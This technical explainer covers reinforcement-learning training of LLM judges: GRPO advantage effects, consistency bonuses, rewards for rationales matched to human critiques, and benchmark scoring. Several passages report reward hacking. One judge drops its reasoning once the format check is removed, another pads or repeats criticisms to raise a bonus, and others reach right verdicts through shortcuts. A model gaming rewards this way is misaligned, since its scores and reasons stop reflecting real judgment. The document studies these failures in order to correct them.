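Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound argument, a mistake or the final letter. The factor $1/\lvert j_i\rvert$ then divides that advantage by the judgment's length. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes this as an implicit bias toward short answers, which is true of correct judgments, since each token in a 300-token judgment is reinforced twice as strongly as a token in a 600-token one. Among wrong judgments, the bias favors longer ones because each of their tokens is penalized less.

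### Groups that teach nothing

If the judgments in a group are all correct or all wrong, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The group then affects the judge only through the KL penalty, which pulls the judge back toward the reference model.

If a judge is right with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group are right or all are wrong, leaving no signal, is $q^G+(1-q)^G$. At $q=0.9$ and $G=8$, this is 43%, almost all of it from groups that are entirely correct. At $q=0.5$, it is under 1%. These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are easier than others, a judge with the same average accuracy produces more groups without a signal, so 43% is the minimum for a judge that averages 90%. In the extreme case, a judge that is always right on nine pairs in ten and always wrong on the tenth would learn nothing.

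Training therefore wastes a larger share of its computation as the judge improves. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, with groups of eight, a 4-billion-parameter judge's validation accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% in 300 steps. If its accuracy on the training pairs was similar, the minimum share of groups without a signal rose from about 2% to 21%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) calls the share of groups without a signal the group-level reward uniformity rate. The paper uses this rate to study policy training, but it is just as easy to log while training a judge.

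The simplest remedy is to remove easy pairs before training, though a pair that is informative at the start may become easy later. Dynamic sampling deals with this during training by discarding groups whose rewards are all equal and sampling more pairs to fill the batch. It comes from DAPO, a GRPO variant from ByteDance, and *APPO* (2026) lists it among four techniques against instability and the loss of variety in a model's outputs. However, the judge still has to write the judgments that are discarded. Dynamic sampling can also remove groups that are useful for another training signal. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) turns it off because its method also uses the tied groups for distillation.

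Larger groups are less likely to be uniform. At $q=0.9$, the share of groups without a signal falls from 66% with four judgments to 43% with eight and 19% with sixteen. But a fixed budget of 1,000 judgments would yield about 86 informative groups of four, 71 of eight or only 51 of sixteen. Larger groups give a steadier estimate of the mean but cover fewer pairs.

Another option is to make the rewards vary for some reason other than the verdict, but this is risky. *MJ1* (2026) trains a judge of images and text with a combination of several rewards. It skips any pair on which every original judgment is wrong, because the judge could otherwise be rewarded only for its formatting.

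Weighting rewards by a judge's confidence can have an unintended effect. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a judge of stories and multiply each reward of 1 or −1 by a weight that depends on the judge's confidence. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the judge gives most of the probability to a few tokens. A correct judgment gets a weight of 0.5 if it is confident and 1.5 if it is uncertain. They then subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If a group has eight correct judgments, half of them confident, the mean reward is 1, so the confident judgments get an advantage of −0.5 and the uncertain ones get +0.5. The update would make the confident correct judgments less likely. When every judgment in a group is wrong, the weights also favor the uncertain ones. Li and colleagues found that entropy rose steadily in their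 largest judge and regard this as healthy exploration. They tested the weighting by training a story-writing policy with and without it, and human readers preferred the weighted version's stories. That test does not show whether the weighting made the judge more accurate.

### Why a consistency bonus can cancel

Raychev and colleagues tried to reduce position bias with a bonus. Their judges write eight judgments of each pair in each order. Each correct judgment earns a reward of 1, plus another 1 if the majority verdict is correct in both orders.

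Let $a_i$ be 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Within the group $g$ for one order, the reward is $r_i=c_g a_i$, where $c_g$ is 2 if the pair earned the bonus and 1 if it did not. The mean reward is then $c_g\bar a$ and the standard deviation is $c_g s_a$, where $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $a_i$. The advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{c_g a_i-c_g\bar a}{c_g s_a}=\frac{a_i-\bar a}{s_a}$$

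The factor $c_g$ cancels out. With six correct judgments out of eight, the rewards with the bonus are 2 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, as before. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Raychev and colleagues therefore credit none of their judges' improvement to the bonus. The average reward still rose as more pairs earned the bonus, although the bonus was not affecting the training.

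*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a closely related result for models that write plans for another model to carry out. If a judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score, the score only rescales the reward for success and provides no information about which plan is better.

A consistency reward changes the relative advantages in a group only if it gives different amounts to two judgments with the same verdict. Otherwise the group has at most two reward values, one for correct and one for wrong, and any two values lead to the same advantages as long as the correct one is higher. Putting both orders into one group would not have preserved the effect of Raychev and colleagues' bonus, since both orders of a pair share the same factor. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would have preserved it, but would also have doubled the advantages for pairs that the judge already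 tended to get right in both orders.

J1's reward, which is 1 only when the verdict is correct in both orders, can pass this test. Whitehouse and colleagues sample five judgments per order but do not say how they match them across orders. Suppose they pair them by number. If judgments 1 to 4 are correct in the first order and judgments 1 and 5 are correct in the second, only the first pair gets a reward of 1. In the first order, judgment 1 then gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5, although three of those four are correct. The reward does not cancel, but it is noisier because each judgment's reward now depends on a separately written partner.

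Over many such draws, the matching shifts training toward the weaker order. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. With a plain correctness reward and large groups, the average advantage of a correct judgment exceeds that of a wrong one by 2.50 in the stronger order and 2.04 in the weaker. With the matched reward, the gaps are 0.86 in the stronger order and 1.71 in the weaker. A correct judgment in the stronger order has a correct partner only 40% of the time, compared with 80% in the weaker order, so the update reinforces it less.

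Averaging over all possible partners, which seems better than random matching, would undo this. *The Art of Interrogation*, a 2026 paper on spatial reasoning, compares the two methods and notes that they give the same expected reward but that averaging reduces the variance. Its models learn without labels, however. If J1's reward were averaged this way, every correct judgment in the stronger order would earn the same amount, the share of correct judgments in the other order. That share is a common factor, so it would cancel just as Raychev and colleagues' bonus did. A majority rule would do no better, because it would set a whole group's factor to 1, which changes nothing, or to 0, which leaves the group without a signal.

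J1's results suggest that its reward did not cancel, since it made the judge more consistent than simply training on both orders did.

*MJ1* avoids the matching problem by testing each judgment separately. After the judge writes a judgment, the software swaps the answers and has the judge redo only its evaluation and scores. The judgment earns the consistency reward if the judge still prefers the same answer after the swap. Two correct judgments in the same group can therefore earn different rewards, depending on what each one contains.

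It is also possible to leave the reward alone and change the advantage. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, split each group between the two orders and add two advantages together, one computed within the order and one across both:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{both}}}{s_{\text{both}}}+\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{order}}}{s_{\text{order}}}$$

Suppose a strongly biased judge gets four out of four right in one order and one out of four in the other. Ordinary GRPO gives every judgment in the first order an advantage of zero, so the judge learns nothing from them. In the second order, it gives the correct judgment an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The combined version gives +0.77 to all four judgments in the first order, and +2.51 to the correct judgment and −1.87 to each wrong one in the second. The equal advantages in the first order have little effect on average, because a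 model's output probabilities must sum to one and cannot all increase. The main change is the wider gap between the advantages of correct and wrong judgments in the second order. Xu and colleagues report that the combined version works better than changing only the training data, and that using the joint advantage alone can make the judge worse.

### GRPO variants compared on a judge

Training a judge on several rewards creates another problem, because GRPO adds the rewards together before normalizing them. A judgment with a correct verdict and bad formatting can then get the same total as one with a wrong verdict and good formatting. A variant called GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group, then takes a weighted sum of the results and normalizes that sum over the whole batch.

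Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-14B in *JudgePanel*. Their judge writes out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict. They first fine-tuned it on about 8,500 transcripts of real discussions among stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning with four rewards, one of them for formatting. They also tried adaptive weights, which rise when a reward is below its target and fall when it is above. The formatting reward stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the others continued to improve.

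| Training of the 14-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Then GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Then GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Then GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Then GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Ordinary GRPO with fixed weights left the judge two points worse on RewardBench than fine-tuning alone, and almost unchanged on RM-Bench. Either modification reversed most of the decline, and using both worked best. This is evidence about combining rewards, so we can learn little from it about a judge like J1, which has only one reward.

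*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* compares three other GRPO variants on a Qwen3-8B policy, without the paper's own additions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, DAPO scored 45.2, GSPO 44.3 and CISPO 42.4. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, GSPO applies the probability ratio to whole outputs instead of tokens, and CISPO clips the ratio but keeps every token's contribution. It is an open question whether the same ranking would hold for judges, whose outputs end in a verdict with only two possible values.

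### Settings on small models

Published training setups for small judges use very similar learning rates, which control the size of each update, but their KL weights vary widely.

| Study | Parameters | Judgments per group | Learning rate | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 8 billion | 5 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues, from instruct models | 7 billion | 7 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
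| Chen and colleagues, from instruct models | 14 billion | 7 | 0.0000007 | 0.001 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 14 billion | 8 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |

The agreement on the learning rate looks more like convention than the result of a search, since none of these studies reports comparing different rates. Raychev and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning.

The best evidence on group size comes from the storytelling judge. Li and colleagues tried sizes from 4 to 16 and settled on eight, because accuracy kept rising beyond that but only slightly. Their judge compares long stories, and even its largest version agreed with professional screenwriters only 68.3% of the time. A judge of easier material would produce more uniform groups and might benefit more from larger groups.

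Whitehouse and colleagues tried KL penalty weights of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 on their 8-billion-parameter judge, and chose 0.01 for its accuracy on development data. Removing the penalty lowered RM-Bench accuracy from 73.4% to 69.8% and RewardBench accuracy from 85.7% to 84.9%. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench rose slightly, and FollowBenchEval did not change. The penalty therefore seems helpful on some tests but not essential. They also tried a bonus for higher entropy, which made the judge's output longer and more repetitive and lowered its accuracy on all six tests, by up to six points.

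The right length of training is harder to state because the amount of data per step varies widely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the best validation results after 100 to 200 steps, with a batch size of 2,048 and eight judgments per group. One hundred steps took about 20 hours on 32 Nvidia A100s, or 640 processor-hours. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge was still improving at step 300, but they list only 16 inputs per step, which would total 4,800. Longer training can also be riskier. When Chen and colleagues skipped distillation, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

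## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

GRPO gives every token of a judgment the same advantage, so a reward for the right letter also reinforces whatever reasons the judge wrote before it. A judge that writes empty reasoning and guesses between the two answers still earns the reward half the time.

Math training suffers less from this problem, because faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number by accident. Developers often remove multiple-choice questions from math datasets or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that pairwise judging has no such fix. They tested judges on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explain their choices. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge gave flawed reasons for 44% of its correct verdicts, compared with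 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reasons, and it counted them as flawed if they differed too much from the human ones. Some of the reasons it counted as flawed may therefore have been sound ones that no annotator mentioned.

Guessing alone does limited harm. Suppose half the judgments in a large group are careful and right 75% of the time, and the other half are guesses. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a careful judgment gets an average advantage of +0.26 and a guess gets −0.26. The update therefore favors careful judgments, although each lucky guess still gets +0.77. A shortcut that works as well as careful reading is more dangerous. If choosing the answer with more headings is also right 75% of the time, both methods get an average advantage of zero, and the reward no longer favors careful reading.

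### Prompts that structure the reasoning

One remedy is to keep the reward unchanged and use the prompt to guide the judge's reasoning. Chen and colleagues do this in RM-R1 with a prompt they call "chain-of-rubrics", which they adopted because free-form reasoning adapted poorly to different kinds of question. The prompt has the judge solve reasoning tasks itself and write weighted criteria for chats. Reasoning tasks include math, coding and questions that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference, while chats include open conversation, stylistic rewriting and safety questions. For both, the judge must quote or summarize the answers in marked passages, which ties its comments to the text.

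This structure can also mislead the judge, which will compare both answers with its own solution even if that solution is wrong. And a judge can fill in every part of the form with poor reasons and still earn +1.

In *Think Twice* (October 2025), Jiao, Zeng and colleagues argue that a judge that considers everything at once does not examine anything in depth. Their "branch-and-rethink" method therefore splits the judgment into two turns. In the first turn, the judge picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety, and lists the critical problems it finds in each answer under those criteria. In the second turn, it rereads the answers with these notes and gives a verdict. The second prompt also tells the judge to put correctness before clarity in tasks that depend on accuracy, and to put fit to the user's intent and novelty first in creative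 work.

They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table compares these models with RM-R1 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which covers 49 everyday scenarios. The figures are percentages.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-rethink, 8 billion | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14 billion | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
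| RM-R1 from an instruct model, 14 billion | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 from an R1-distilled model, 14 billion | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |

The branch-and-rethink judges started from a newer model than RM-R1 and also trained on HelpSteer3, so their lead can't all come from the two turns. Variants trained from the same starting model are better evidence of the turns' effect. When Jiao and colleagues removed the second turn, the 14-billion-parameter judge lost 3.7 points on RMB. Keeping two turns but replacing the first with a general evaluation lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Merging both turns into one prompt also lowered accuracy, and so did adding a third or fourth turn. The 8-billion-parameter judge is slower than a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, taking 9.5 seconds per pair on two Nvidia H100s compared with 5.1.

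The branch-and-rethink reward still covers only the verdict and the format. A right verdict earns 0, a wrong one −10 and a malformed output −100. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format check and rewarded only the verdict, the judge learned to give its final answer without reasoning.

But such a large penalty can distort an update. If a group of eight has five right verdicts, two wrong ones and one malformed output, the mean reward is −15 and the standard deviation is 32.4. The right verdicts get an advantage of +0.46 and the wrong ones get +0.15, so the update reinforces both. This should matter mainly early in training, before the judge has learned the format.

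Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding the first turn separately. They had no correct answer to check it against, so they estimated its value from the second turns that followed. This nearly doubled the computation, and the resulting signal was too erratic to stabilize training.

### Scoring a judge's reasons against human ones

Human explanations can supply the missing standard. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses these explanations first to evaluate a judge's reasons and then to reward them.

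In one example, a user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. Human experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A never names the product, uses hashtags that don't suit an ad, and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. The reasons from o3-mini included B's emoji, its neatly labeled options, and its heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters. It never checked A's length and made none of the experts' four points, while the larger o3 made three of them.

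Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge, such as o3-mini, reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model hides its real goals so that training won't change them.

The researchers built their measure from 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into atomic points, each a specific claim with one criticism. It dropped vague remarks, duplicates and neutral statements. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4. They checked 93 lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

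A judge then lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model compares them with the human points. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score, from 0 to 1, for how fully the judge's reason $j$ makes human point $i$. A vague reason, such as "B is more detailed", scores 0. Over $N$ pairs, where pair $k$ has $n_k$ human points, rationale consistency is

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

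Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching that pairs human points with the judge's reasons, using each at most once. The formula takes the matching with the highest total. Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could get credit for several points with one sweeping reason. In the Tips example, o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0. In these tests, every judge had to list the same number of reasons, such as five, so no judge could raise its score by listing more.

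The best of 19 models scored only about 40%. The measure is a form of recall. It counts how many of the annotators' criticisms the judge found and ignores valid points that the annotators missed, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were wrong.

### A reward that multiplies reasons by the verdict

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues turn the matched reasons into a score called average precision. Suppose the judge lists $m$ reasons and the people made $n$ points. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 if not, and let $P_k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is

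$$R=R_{\text{correct}}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P_k\,I_k$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores $(1+2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be $(1/4+2/5)/4$, or 0.16. The judge therefore earns more by putting important reasons first.

Under the formula, adding a reason to the end of the list never lowers the score, and raises it if the reason happens to match. The limit on the number of reasons applied only in testing, so the judge could raise its score during training by padding its list.

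Multiplying by the verdict is necessary. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
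| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The new reward raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench, and the larger model's by 2.2 and 6.3. The JudgeBench gains amount to 32 of the 350 pairs for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. Of the smaller model's 32 pairs, 17 were knowledge questions, on which the verdict-only judge scored 55.8%, barely better than chance.

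Verdict-only training made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, whereas the multiplied reward raised it to 37%. On 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, verdict-only training lowered consistency from 24% to 17%, and the multiplied reward left it at 25%. Most of the improvement therefore appeared on the dataset that also supplied the training reasons.

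Training also changed the kind of reasons the judges gave. Before training, 18% of reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this to 62%, and the multiplied reward cut it to 0.05%. The drop may partly be because the human lists consist of specific faults. Praise rarely matches a fault, so it earned little reward.

### Approval by a second judge

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a second model approves its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The second model identifies the deciding factors in a reference explanation and checks whether the judge named them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge criticizes the tone, the second model rejects the judgment even if the verdict is right.

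The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with PPO, using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the second model. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for testing, but it would have cost too much to use in training. In the table, "unsound" is the share of right verdicts whose reasons Gemini rejected. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, and PPE Preference consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. All figures are percentages.

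| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | Unsound | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Unsound | PPE Preference: accuracy | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 82.7 | 24.6 | 62.2 | 45.2 |
| 8 billion, verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| 8 billion, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 89.8 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| 14 billion, before training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
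| 14 billion, verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| 14 billion, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

Verdict-only training clearly harmed the larger judge's reasoning but hardly changed the smaller one's. R-Align reduced unsound reasoning in every comparison. It changed accuracy much less, by under one point in five of the six comparisons with verdict-only training and by 3.9 points in the other. A benchmark that records only verdicts would not show most of what R-Align changed.

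### A bonus for matching human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in January 2026, keep the full reward for a right verdict and add a bonus for good reasons:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda B & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. $B$ is 1 if the judge's main arguments are similar enough to those in the human critique, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 mini measures the similarity with an F1 score, which combines the share of the human critique's arguments that the judge also made with the share of the judge's arguments that appear in the human critique.

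Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict the bonus. They kept updating it during the judge's training because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. In an earlier experiment, giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and rewarding just the verdict on the rest worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

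In a controlled comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) When the researchers also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, the average was 62.8%.

### One group of judgments under four rewards

The invented example below shows how these rewards change an update. The model judges the same pair eight times, and people made four points about that pair. Six verdicts are right, but only judgments 1 and 2 give reasons good enough to earn the second judge's approval or the bonus, which has a weight of 0.5 here. Each cell gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. R-Align used PPO, so its advantages would differ.

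| Judgment | Verdict | Reasons that match human points | Verdict only | Gated by approval | Multiplied | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | All three | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 0.75 (+2.27) | 1.5 (+1.15) |
| 2 | Right | First and third of three | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 0.42 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.15) |
| 3 | Right | Last of four | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.06 (−0.35) | 1 (+0.23) |
| 4, 5, 6 | Right | None | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.59) | 1 (+0.23) |
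| 7 | Wrong | First two of three | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.59) | 0 (−1.61) |
| 8 | Wrong | None | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.59) | 0 (−1.61) |

The verdict-only reward reinforces judgments 4 to 6 as strongly as judgment 1. The gate and the multiplied reward both discourage them, but they also treat a right verdict with worthless reasons the same as a wrong verdict, and they reduce the push against wrong verdicts by two thirds. The bonus keeps that push almost intact but still slightly reinforces the lucky judgments. Judgment 7 gets no credit under any of the four rewards, even though it correctly identifies two faults.

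Rewarding reasons also makes easy pairs useful again. If a judge is right 90% of the time and only the verdict is rewarded, at least 43% of groups of eight give no training signal because all eight judgments get the same reward. If a second judge must also approve the reasons, and does so for 60% of right verdicts, each judgment succeeds 54% of the time. Fewer than 1% of groups then get identical rewards, assuming all pairs are equally hard. On a hard pair, the second judge can instead remove a misleading signal. If the only right verdict in a group of eight is a lucky guess, a verdict-only reward gives it an advantage of +2.65, but if the second judge rejects its reasons, all eight judgments get an advantage of zero.

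### Where the reasons and the second judge come from

All three methods need good explanations to compare with, and few datasets contain them. Wang, Liu and colleagues doubt that language models can supply them, since even the best models found so few of the annotators' points. Lai and colleagues nevertheless relied on Gemini 3 Pro for most of their reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of three annotators. For datasets with only labels, they gave it the label and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. They told it to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. When a label is wrong, Gemini therefore produces a confident argument for the worse answer, and the judge has to reproduce that argument to earn its reward.

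Gemini also graded the reasons in the R-Align tests, and it marked its own unsound less often than any other model's (5.6% on HelpSteer3). This is weak evidence that its reasons were sound, because it was comparing them with references it had written itself.

The second judge also makes mistakes. On 53 judgments with right verdicts, Gemini's decisions agreed with human decisions at an F1 score of 0.90. That is only 0.15 higher than a judge would score by approving everything, if people approved about 60% of the judgments, as Gemini did on the full benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied the training reward, agreed with Gemini at an F1 score of 0.84 on HelpSteer3 and 0.91 on RewardBench 2, so its errors add to Gemini's.

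A human critique for reference makes the second judge much more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand and asked models whether each was correct. Without a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% and GPT-5 mini on 49%. When the models compared each critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used in training, still misjudged seven of the 49.

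Random mistakes of this kind weaken the signal, as random label errors do, but a judge can learn to exploit systematic ones. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the share of human arguments that the judge found, the judge wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark accuracy fell. They switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant criticisms. Late in a longer run, the judge began repeating the same criticism, which raised its bonus while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

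### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

Even a perfect match with human reasons can't show that those reasons led the judge to its verdict. The judge writes its reasons first, so they can influence the verdict, but it may already favor one answer and write reasons to justify it. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect this of their verdict-only judge, which often seemed to choose a winner and then praise it. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge contradicted itself, which shows that its verdict doesn't always follow from its reasons. Rewarding both encourages good reasons and correct verdicts, but doesn't test whether one depends on the other. A more direct test would be to alter the reasons, for instance by deleting the decisive fault, and see whether the verdict changes.

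The accuracy gains on JudgeBench suggest, but don't prove, that better reasons help the judge decide correctly. The reasons can also be useful in their own right. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that training with their judge produced better policies. They also gave its critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to revise answers using only those critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the revised programs solved 87.2%, compared with 82.3% (eight fewer problems) when the critiques came from a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

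## How accuracy on many tasks becomes one number

Researchers usually report a judge's accuracy as one percentage per benchmark, and many then average these percentages across benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own rule for combining hundreds or thousands of comparisons of different kinds into its percentage. A different rule can change the apparent benefit of training by several percentage points, even though the judge is the same.

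### What the main benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Size | Correct means | Chance level | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | The better answer wins | 50% | Mean of four categories |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | The right answer beats three wrong ones | 25% | Mean of six domains |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | The right answer wins | 50% | Mean of four domains |
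| RMB | 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists | The better answer wins; in a list, the best answer beats all the others | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists | Mean of four subsets |
| PPE Preference | About 10,200 pairs | The verdict matches a person's vote | 50% | All pairs pooled |
| PPE Correctness | About 12,800 pairs from 2,555 prompts | The right answer wins | 50% | Mean of five source benchmarks |
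| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | The right answer wins in both orders | 25% for coin flips | All pairs pooled |

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled RewardBench largely from existing datasets. Its Chat category is easy because it mostly pairs answers from strong models with answers from much weaker ones. Safety tests whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a real answer when the request only sounds dangerous. Reasoning has 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs and 447 math pairs. In the math pairs, a person wrote the right solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a judge might choose correctly by recognizing the human's writing instead of finding the mistake.

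*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new prompts from real users and gives the reward model four answers instead of two. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. One of its domains, Ties, consists of questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

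*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh a small error. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Each prompt in the benchmark has a right and a wrong answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that a comparison counts as easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, then one of the best reward models, scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

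*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from GPT-4, which listed up to five features of a good answer to each prompt and then scored the answers against them. In a sample of pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's preferences 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A judge that scores well above 80% on the pairs therefore agrees with GPT-4 more often than people do, but it may not be a better judge. The lists of answers are harder than the pairs because one wrong comparison makes the whole list wrong. Random rankings would average at most 42% overall, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 49.0% is better than guessing, even though it is below 50%.

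In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE Correctness by sampling 32 answers to each prompt from one model and drawing five pairs from them, each with one right and one wrong answer. For PPE Preference, they collected 16,038 votes and left ties out of the accuracy calculation.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from GPT-4o to the same question, so that style would reveal little about which is correct. It has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. Judges see each pair in both orders, and a judge can still get credit if it picks the right answer in one order and declares a tie in the other.

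### High scores from small open models

The table gives some of the highest scores that researchers reported for small open models in 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may have scored higher.

| Benchmark | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.7% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | Qian and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge |
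| RMB | 81.2% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
| PPE Preference | 70.6% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
| PPE Correctness | 75.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | Qwen3-14B, rewarded for its reasons and its verdict |

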